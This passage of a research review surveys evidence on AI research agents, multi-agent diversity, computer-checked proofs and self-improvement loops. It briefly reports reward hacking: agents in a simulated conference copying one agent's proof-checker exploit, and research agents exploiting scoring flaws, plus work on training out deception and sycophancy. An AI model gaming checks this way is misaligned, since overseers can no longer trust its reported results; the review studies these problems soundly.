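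It is less clear how much the failures matter for self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores. If most progress comes from raising scores, agents with these faults could still contribute a great deal.

### Choosing what to study

Unlike these experiments, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) asked autonomous research agents to decide which question mattered. The agents produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and rated their novelty and generality low. The kind of research the agents did also changed with the one or two sentences used to describe the research area.

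*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested newer models on a smaller version of this choice. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers about language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small follow-up experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. A separate agent then attempted all 415, regardless of rank, and three AI models judged the results.

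The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, so the 38% is weak evidence of good judgement. The agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest.

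The agents' predictions were better than using the average success rate, but no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals, so the agents' reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage. Since the study has no human comparison, it can't show that people would choose better. It also relied on AI judges, which seem to share the agents' preference for the obvious.

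Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used human judges instead. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a model, and the researchers often disagreed. One group's ratings predicted another's only 53% of the time. This rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues dropped any rating given without strong confidence. They also required a clear gap between the two proposals' ratings, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

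The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower, though with so few pairs, a score slightly under 50% may be bad luck. The results show no sign of the rapid improvement that models made on ARC-AGI-3.

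The test has weaknesses of its own. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one fits it. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had reached a considered opinion, because the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had done very little reasoning. The researchers may also have been wrong about which proposals would have succeeded, and nobody carried them out to check.

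### Which gaps are closing

Models have improved fastest on tasks where a game, a proof checker or a score can show whether they have succeeded. There is less evidence on tasks that only people can judge, and it is less encouraging. The shadow evaluations used models that have since been overtaken, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with stronger ones. But results on ordinary office work suggest that some of the gap remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

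These experiments give no evidence of a limit on every possible system, because models of the same generation differ too much. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, while other models of similar ability stayed close to it. These differences probably come from training.

Poor judgement also seems more likely to slow self-improvement than to put a ceiling on it, as long as it is better than guessing. Suppose that a laboratory repeatedly chooses between two proposals, one of which is worth more than the other by a fixed amount. A perfect judge would gain a certain amount over flipping a coin. On average, a judge who is right 60% of the time captures a fifth of that gain, and one who is right 77% of the time captures just over half. At 50%, judgement adds nothing. A ceiling could arise if the system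 could not tell any of the remaining improvements from mistakes, and if testing them didn't reveal the difference either.

More computing power does little to fix this directly. The agents in ResearchArena did no better with faster chips, and those in the shadow evaluations didn't use the computing power they had. The agents lack experience of being right and wrong. Small experiments can provide it cheaply. Kanke spent about $15 on average to have one agent propose five experiments and another run them, so a laboratory could collect thousands of results to learn from. But when an agent decides which line of research will matter in five years, it takes five years to find out whether it was right.

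Human scientists have the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Hall thinks science advances anyway because a community can try many ideas at once. AI systems could do the same if their ideas differed enough. But when Kanke gave one paper to the four larger models, working both alone and in teams, all eight runs listed the same experiment first.

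## Experiments on groups of AI systems and their diversity

If every agent in a laboratory thinks of the same experiment first, as Kanke's agents did, adding more agents gets that experiment done sooner but doesn't widen the search. How much this matters depends on how much a group benefits from variety.

### Why variety might matter

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the idea in its simplest form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under his law of requisite variety, a system can control its situation only if it has a different response for every disturbance that needs one. A clinic that stocks three medicines can't cure nine diseases that each need their own, however clever its doctors are. The limit applies to the number of responses, not the number of agents, so one doctor with nine medicines would be enough, and one sufficiently versatile model might be too.

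Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in 2004 that a varied group can beat a group of more able members. In their simulation, problem solvers look for the highest number on a long ring of numbers. Each solver can look only certain distances ahead, such as 2, 5 and 11 places, and gets stuck when none of those places holds a higher number. Another solver, with different distances, then takes over. Ten solvers picked at random did slightly better on average than the ten best, because the best ones were more alike and tended to get stuck in the same places.

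Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that its assumptions contain its conclusion. In the proof, the "best" group consists of copies of a single solver, which sometimes gets stuck. Hong and Page also assume that for every sticking point, the pool contains a solver that can get past it. A large enough random group will include all of those solvers, so it outperforms the copies.

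Thompson is right that this tells us little about human teams, since they aren't made up of clones. But a laboratory that runs a thousand copies of its best model does something very similar. For AI, the other assumption is the doubtful one, that at least one available system can get past any given obstacle.

Variety also matters when a group votes. As in the pub quiz, unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out and shared ones don't. The majority of 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 60% if they are identical copies. Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose the judges estimate a quantity and average their estimates, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always rise and fall together). Then *N* judges are worth only

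*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges is worth more than two.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

### How alike the models are

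The last row of the table comes from a measurement in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, consulting all three models was worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

The gap between models and people is probably smaller than those figures suggest. When something surprising happens, even excellent forecasters who have never communicated will be wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from the events. The human range also comes from earlier research on different questions.

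*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. This happened more often with models from the same developer and with more accurate models. If better models make more similar mistakes, self-improvement could reduce the variety among them. Part of the effect may be harmless, though, because some wrong answers are nearly right and a good model is more likely to pick one of those.

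The best-known evidence concerns open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and re-examined answers from 43 models in the original study. The river appeared in 81% of the new answers and 90% of the old ones. The weaver appeared in only 3% of the old ones, and many other comparisons, including thieves, trains and glaciers, each appeared occasionally.

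So the models heavily favour one idea but can produce others. It isn't clear that people would do better, since neither study compared the models with people, and time as a river is among the oldest human metaphors.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question how the original study measured similarity. The study counted two answers as alike if their similarity score was above 0.8, and about 61% of pairs met this threshold. But 20% to 32% of pairs that express different ideas also meet it, simply because they respond to the same request. The models' answers therefore meet the threshold two to three times as often as this baseline, a much smaller gap than in the original comparison, which used answers to unrelated requests.

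### Restoring variety with prompts, roles and mixed models

Two agents can differ because they run on different models. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) points out that agents running on the same model can also behave differently. This second kind of variety is much easier to create, since a laboratory only has to change the agents' instructions.

Changing the instructions reduces repetition, but perhaps not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective ones cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

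Mixing models may improve results further. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) tested teams of a proposer, an opponent and a mediator on 500 questions about images. When one model played all three roles, the team scored 64.8%, 68.0% or 70.2%, depending on the model. A team that mixed models scored 72.4%, but this is weak evidence because its lead over the best single-model team was only 11 questions. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Different roles and different models each helped, and two agents that differed in both ways did better than 16 identical ones.

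However, adding variety can make a team less able. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams with five copies each of two small models did worse than teams of only the better model in six of eight comparisons. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, one mixed team scored 33.7%, while the team of only the better model scored 58.8%. A weaker model adds different answers, but many are wrong, and the other members have to identify which.

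The members also have to stay different once they start talking. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), every team built on a single model failed completely on at least one task, but different model families did well on different tasks, so a mixed group could cover more of them. This variety collapsed within one round when the agents exchanged complete solutions. Hierarchy can also reduce variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that teams organised around an authority produced a narrower range of ideas. Mixing models restored some of that range, though the researchers tested this on only a few topics.

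Groups of AI systems don't inevitably lose their diversity. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studied debates in teams of up to 30 agents, agents from the same model family still agreed with each other more than with other agents at the end. In *AgentFugue* (2026), four different models shared notes through a common store instead of debating, and all of them improved. The weaker models gained more than ten points and the strongest gained a few. Sharing findings may preserve variety better than sharing finished answers, but the comparison is loose because the studies used different models and tasks.

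### Teams against single agents

A team usually does more work than a single agent, so comparing their scores directly is unfair. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to see how much this matters. In one of them, a single run was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, 74.7%. The gain came from having five answers, and the discussion reduced it. Across the studies, 53 of 123 apparent gains over a single run disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times and vote.

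Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer abandon it. Accuracy then moves towards

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 67%,

wherever it starts. A team that begins at 50% rises to 55% after one round, while a team that begins at 80% falls to 76%. In this model, the better the agents already are, the less they gain from talking.

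*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger experiment. The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies and matching the tools and computing budget. Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, though the type of task mattered even more.

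| Task | Worst kind of team, compared with a single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps that a single agent can finish in three turns. One team split this task among three agents, giving the recipe to one, the inventory to another, and the crafting to a third, although they could all already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages. Coordination overhead ranged from 58% to 515% of a single agent's workload, depending on the kind of team.

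These figures come from models that are well out of date, and some of the tests used only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best form of organisation for 87% of the cases set aside to test it.

There is also a theoretical argument for single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to teams. An agent's messages are made from information that a single agent could have had in full, so they can't contain more about the answer than that information does. The argument assumes that one agent can take everything in and use it well, so it doesn't apply when the material is too long for one model to read or when agents start with different information. But having different information isn't enough for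 a team to do well. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a decision among copies of an open model, their debates led to the right choice less often than guessing at random among the four options would have.

With a more recent model, the main benefit of a team was speed. In *RoboTeam* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol controlled groups of robot arms, either as a single agent or as one of three kinds of team. All four systems completed between 27 and 29 tasks, but the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on a typical task. With the largest groups of arms, the median task took a single agent 22 hours and a hierarchical team 5.5 hours. However, the teams read far more text than the single agent. One team added helpers only when there was work to share, which cut the number of messages in a typical task from 471 to 184 but left it somewhat slower than the other teams.

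AI teams do better in comparisons with human teams. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from AI teams of the same sizes. The AI ideas had an average creativity score of 0.297, and the human ones 0.151. But single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, so nearly all of the advantage came from the models rather than from teamwork. The best kind of team beat a single agent for all three models that the researchers tested both alone and in teams, although picking the best of several kinds afterwards favours the teams. An average score also doesn't measure variety, since a thousand copies of one good idea would have a high average.

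### Two enormous proofs

The most impressive AI teams of 2026 worked on formalisation, which means rewriting mathematical proofs in a computer-checkable language such as Lean. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995. Dozens of agents took 11 days to formalise it, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional human instructions about priorities.

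In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The way the agents were organised mattered. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build it, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The agents used the tree to choose what to prove next, and could work on separate branches without interfering with each other.

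There is much less evidence that diversity mattered. Anthropic's agents all ran on one general-purpose model. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a later team of 1,000 agents, again on a single model, that reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says formalising the theorem with the new model took 30 hours.

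The agents also had a plan to follow. Wiles's proof already existed, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that Axiom gave its agents at the start. Lean rejected every invalid step, so it didn't matter much whether the agents tended to miss the same errors. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result.

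Axiom's project involved more than translation. It found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, one of which required proving a major theorem a different way, and it produced a new result in group theory. Perhaps a more varied team would have found these repairs sooner. Neither company compared a mixed team with a team of copies, so the projects provide good evidence for parallel work on checkable tasks but almost no evidence about diversity.

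Dependencies between tasks limit how much parallel work can speed up a project. A separate project led from Tsinghua University has formalised several theorems on the way to the same classification. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that one of these theorems depends on a network of 30,298 statements, whose longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels. If every statement took equally long to prove, an unlimited number of agents could work at most about 66 times as fast as one, because the 458 levels must be proved in order. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast.

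### Whether a group can pass the limits of its members

Genewein and colleagues base their case for collectives on human institutions, much as Chollet attributes most human ability to civilisation rather than to individual brains. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, partly because they work in parallel and partly because they specialise. Human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to thousands of people at once, whereas an AI system in charge of a group might communicate with every member directly. Specialisation can also free up resources, as it freed Einstein from farming and hunting so that he could work out general relativity. If the group spends those resources on more specialists, the benefits could compound.

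Whether a group gets past a plateau depends on why its members are stuck. If each attempt has a small chance of producing the missing idea and a checker can recognise it, repeated attempts by copies of one model are enough, as with the unreliable agents in ResearchGym. If that model can never produce the idea, more copies won't help, but a different model might. If there is no checker and the members have to vote, a group can do worse than an individual. For example, when 101 independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

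Groups can also spread a fault that one member discovers. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The group had some variety of behaviour, but no arrangement that let the honest agents stop the others.

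None of this looks like a limit on every possible system. Models are probably alike in large part because laboratories train them on similar text with similar methods. A laboratory could deliberately train different ones if it paid for several training runs instead of one. Poor coordination seems even easier to fix, since a change of platform rescued the Fermat project. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

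When there is a good evaluator, a lack of variety mostly wastes time and computing power, because the group repeats itself until something passes the test. On fuzzy problems, it could limit how far the group gets, since agents with the same blind spot may approve each other's mistakes. More computing power helps little there if it is only used to run more copies. With a correlation of 0.77 between judges, going from 3 judges to 100 adds the equivalent of about a tenth of one independent judge.

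Human scientists share this weakness to some extent and still make progress. But if the forecasting figures are roughly right, people are much less alike than models, and a hundred people are equivalent to three to nine independent judges. A laboratory that relies on human researchers has some of that variety and could lose it by automating their work.

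## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves

Most experiments measure what models and groups of models can do at one moment. In a self-improvement loop, each round starts from the result of the last, so mistakes and losses of variety can build up along with the gains. How far a loop gets depends heavily on how much outside information it receives.

### Loops with no outside signal

The simplest loop changes only an answer. A model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it, with no outside check on whether the revision is better. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models mostly couldn't correct their own reasoning this way, and sometimes made their answers worse. Those models are long outdated, but Chen and colleagues report in their survey that researchers have largely given up on the method. Almost every new system bases its criticism on something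 external, such as running the code or looking up a source.

The survey also describes the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds on four kinds of task. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded their answers instead of improving them. A single outside check in the third round led the models to add more new information again.

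Loops that retrain a model on its own output can do more lasting damage through model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024. Rare cases disappear from the output, which eventually degenerates. These loops have no step that checks the text before the next model learns from it.

The usual reply is that laboratories don't have to throw away their real data. For example, suppose a program estimates the average height in a town from 100 real measurements. Heights vary by about 10 centimetres, so its first estimate is typically off by 1 centimetre. It then generates 100 new measurements around that estimate, uses them to make a new estimate, and repeats the process. If it keeps only the newest batch, the errors accumulate, and after 100 batches it is typically off by 10 centimetres. If it keeps every batch, including the real one, the typical error never rises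 above about 1.3 centimetres.

But the error never falls below 1 centimetre either. Keeping the real data prevents collapse, but the program learns nothing new about the town. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, consistent with the theorem by Zenil and colleagues, but that no practical system needs to run one. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

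The problems used in a self-improvement loop can also become less varied. In one kind of self-play training, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. The setter tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, so the solver has less and less to learn.

Training can become unstable even when the reward always comes from a real test of success. In a study by Lin that the survey covers, the first-attempt pass rate of models trained to write code rose, then fell sharply, sometimes almost to zero. Standard techniques for keeping a model close to its earlier version didn't prevent the fall.

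### Loops with an automatic checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a model to propose programs and an automatic test to pick out the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, better schedules for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. Chen and colleagues consider it the clearest example so far of AI output feeding back into AI development. The feedback is indirect, though, because the search improves the programs without changing the model.

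In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of search to an agent's own code. They dropped Schmidhuber's requirement that a program prove each change beneficial, and tested the changes instead. The first agent consisted of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two basic tools, for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, a second model diagnosed an agent's failures from its logs, the agent rewrote its own code to address them, and the new version attempted a set of programming tasks. The archive kept every version that could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent, and later rounds could start from these versions.

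The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the experiment with parts removed, and used a second test, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version of the experiment | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
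| Full system after 80 rounds | 50% | 38% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 40% | 30% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. An archive adds variety, but it also lets the system go back after a bad change. The version that always builds on the best agent can go back too, and it recovers well over half of the progress lost by removing the archive. The remaining gap, about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, is the benefit of exploring less promising branches. This benefit is probably real, because three repeats of the full system on Polyglot differed by only a few points. The final SWE-bench agent also had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, and a system that always built on the best agent would have passed them over.

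Lenat's EURISKO could also alter the rules that guided its search, but it stalled. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a much better source of proposals, a model trained on an enormous amount of human code, so its success doesn't show that self-modification alone would have been enough.

### Whether the improver gets better at improving

For self-improvement to be recursive, each version must also be better at producing the next. To test this, researchers can rerun the loop with the original agent making every change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this lowered the SWE-bench score by 11 points, and progress tapered off early. *SelfSearch* (2026) made the same comparison with a GPT model and a DeepSeek model and found drops of only 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively.

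Programming is a favourable case because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the two skills differ, using agents that could also rewrite the procedure that generates changes. Over 100 rounds, the agents learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. The typical run ended with 71% accuracy on the papers, compared with zero when the original agent made every change.

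The zero exaggerates the difference, since the starting agent failed partly because it didn't put its answers in the required format. In a second, more informative experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took improvers from the earlier runs and gave them 50 rounds on the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The typical score rose from 0 to 0.63, while the original improver again made no progress. This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving in general, not only at one task.

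The advantage almost disappeared in a longer run. When both kinds of agent had 200 rounds and could keep changing their own improvement procedure, the experienced agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience clearly made the agents improve faster, but there was no clear evidence that it raised the level they reached.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar loop to an agent that does AI research. Over eight days, the loop proposed 99 rewrites of the agent's harness and accepted seven. It graded each new agent on research tasks with a fixed budget, using data the agent never saw. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company Weco had developed over two years.

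The seventh improvement came at attempt 85, so the run ended without an obvious plateau. The gains carried over to four outside tests, including a weather-forecasting test unlike anything in the loop. On two of them, though, the version from attempt 47 did better than the final one. On a separate set of tasks, the share of runs in which the agent exploited flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing in the loop rewarded the agent for avoiding such exploits.

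The main run was less recursive than the title suggests. Weco's own agent, running on a stronger model, proposed all 99 rewrites, so the agents being rewritten did not improve themselves. When one of the new agents took over proposing rewrites, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was any better at the task, and more runs were too expensive.

### Loops that train a model

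In all of these checker-based loops, the model itself stays frozen. In *A-Evolve-Training*, by contrast, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) automated nearly all of the training after the first stage. They entered a public contest to improve a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model at logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried changes to the training data and methods, trained the model, and wrote up the results. Another agent used them to plan the next round. Nobody intervened between the initial set-up and the final entry, which scored 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry. At the start of June 2026, the entry ranked eighth out of about 4,000.

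| Round | Internal development score | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record, largely by training the model on equation puzzles, its most obvious weakness. The contest score hardly changed. When the agents then gave those puzzles less weight, the model's internal score on them fell, but its contest score didn't get worse. The goal for the fourth round was therefore changed from raising the internal score to making changes that should help in the contest, even if they lowered the internal score.

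Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery by the loop itself. The correction was impressive, but they had already given the planning agent fixed rules to trust the contest score over the internal one and to treat a gap between the two as a warning. Without an outside score, the third round would have looked like a breakthrough.

The contest gains shrank from 0.02 to 0.01 a round, but four rounds of a single run, with scores rounded to two decimal places, can't establish a trend. The loop was also only partly recursive, because every round started from the same code and carried over only the lessons from earlier rounds, and the model that the agents trained didn't become one of the agents.

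An earlier design had specialist agents for data, training and evaluation that passed their work to one another like a human team. It failed because unnoticed variations in one agent's work carried over into the next agent's and made the results impossible to compare. Identically designed agents did better when each explored a different direction and did the whole job alone.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of model misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip and was scored on several public tests combined. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours,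 or until progress stopped.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best of about 150 scored attempts is partly due to luck.

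The agents' methods varied little. For sycophancy, 98% used the same basic approach. Across the ten faults, the variety of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly while scores kept rising. Giving five agents five different human ideas to start from didn't help. Variety in the evaluator mattered more, since methods the agents had optimised against a single test didn't generalise. A narrow range of ideas was not a major obstacle, at least on well-defined problems like these.

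In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set raised the model's score to 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Of the experiments described here, this one came closest to having one model help build a better one, although the audit measured only those ten faults.

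### The evaluation problem

Each of these loops replaces human judgement with some other signal. Chen and colleagues argue that a loop can get only as far as that substitute allows, and they rank the substitutes from most to least reliable:

1. Formal checkers, such as programs that verify proofs, never accept an invalid step.
2. Running the result shows whether a program passes its tests, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
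3. Learned judges, such as a model that marks essays, are limited by their own competence.
4. The model's own confidence or consistency is the cheapest signal and the easiest to satisfy without improving.

They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator is most reliable, but call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Other causes may explain part of the pattern. Laboratories train their models heavily on mathematics and code, and tasks whose results are easy to check attract more researchers.

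Still, there are good reasons to expect the pattern. When a model judges its own work, a reward based on confidence reinforces the mistakes it is most confident about. When a separate learned judge scores the work, harder optimisation improves the work at first, but later raises only the scores. The third round of the NVIDIA contest showed a mild form of the same problem, although its evaluator was a test rather than a learned judge.

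The survey also summarises a position paper by Schaul, which gives three conditions under which a system could master any ability without outside input. The system's feedback must be informative enough and match the real goal, its experience must cover a broad enough range, and it must have enough capacity to learn. AlphaGo Zero met all three because the rules of Go supplied reliable feedback, self-play covered a vast range of positions, and its network was large enough.

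AI research meets these conditions less well. Fuzzy problems violate the condition on feedback, and a group of agents that all think of the same experiment violates the condition on coverage. A model that can't form the concepts a problem requires lacks the relevant capacity, however many parameters it has. However, the conditions apply to a system with no outside input, and a laboratory can get feedback and experience from the world.

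Some recent systems try to improve the evaluator along with the agent. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this solves the problem or only moves it. They also point out that even with a perfectly honest evaluator, a loop can keep optimising for a goal that no longer matters, and nothing inside the loop would reveal this.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger for safety research. Much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's success is only weak evidence against this, because they deliberately chose faults that public tests could already measure.

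### Plateaus and true ceilings

Many self-improvement loops level off. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a run of 40 rounds in which nearly all the improvement came in the first few. *StudyBench* (2026) tested whether a small model could use textbooks to get better at olympiad problems, and followed five loops as they used more computing time. The totals ranged from 8 to 614 hours of work by one chip. All five loops ended in a noisy plateau or a decline, and the one that used the most computing time didn't reach the highest plateau. Another made an early jump and then gained nothing from the last 54 of its 62.5 hours.

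So a short budget did not hold those loops back. But *StudyBench* concludes that further progress needs a different loop, not that it is impossible. *Organon* (2026) describes a different loop, in which the agent can revise its own search method. On a geometry problem about placing points, the agent's best result did not improve for 35 attempts, until it began to allocate computing time differently. On another problem, the best result did not improve for 41 attempts, until the agent showed its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions. Some of these plateaus might have ended anyway, but in seven other runs the original search method never improved on the starting program, and every gain came after a revision.

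A frozen model can also cause a plateau. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that changes to the harness can postpone this limit but not remove it. It proposes an experiment to test this but doesn't run it. More copies of the same model may not help much. In the paper's tests, 30 agents from one model family all failed on at least one task, and most of them failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

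Replacing the model can lift this kind of limit immediately. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their final agent, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench without any further rounds of self-improvement. Frozen models also differ in how much they can learn from keeping notes. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), some improved substantially on new games with experience, while others barely changed, often because they didn't use their notes.

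A system's scores can stop rising because it has nearly mastered the test or because the test doesn't measure what is improving. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) therefore treats a plateau as a reason to change the measurement. When gains stay below a set threshold for several rounds, the system examines its failures in finer detail, then moves to harder problems and finally to related tasks.

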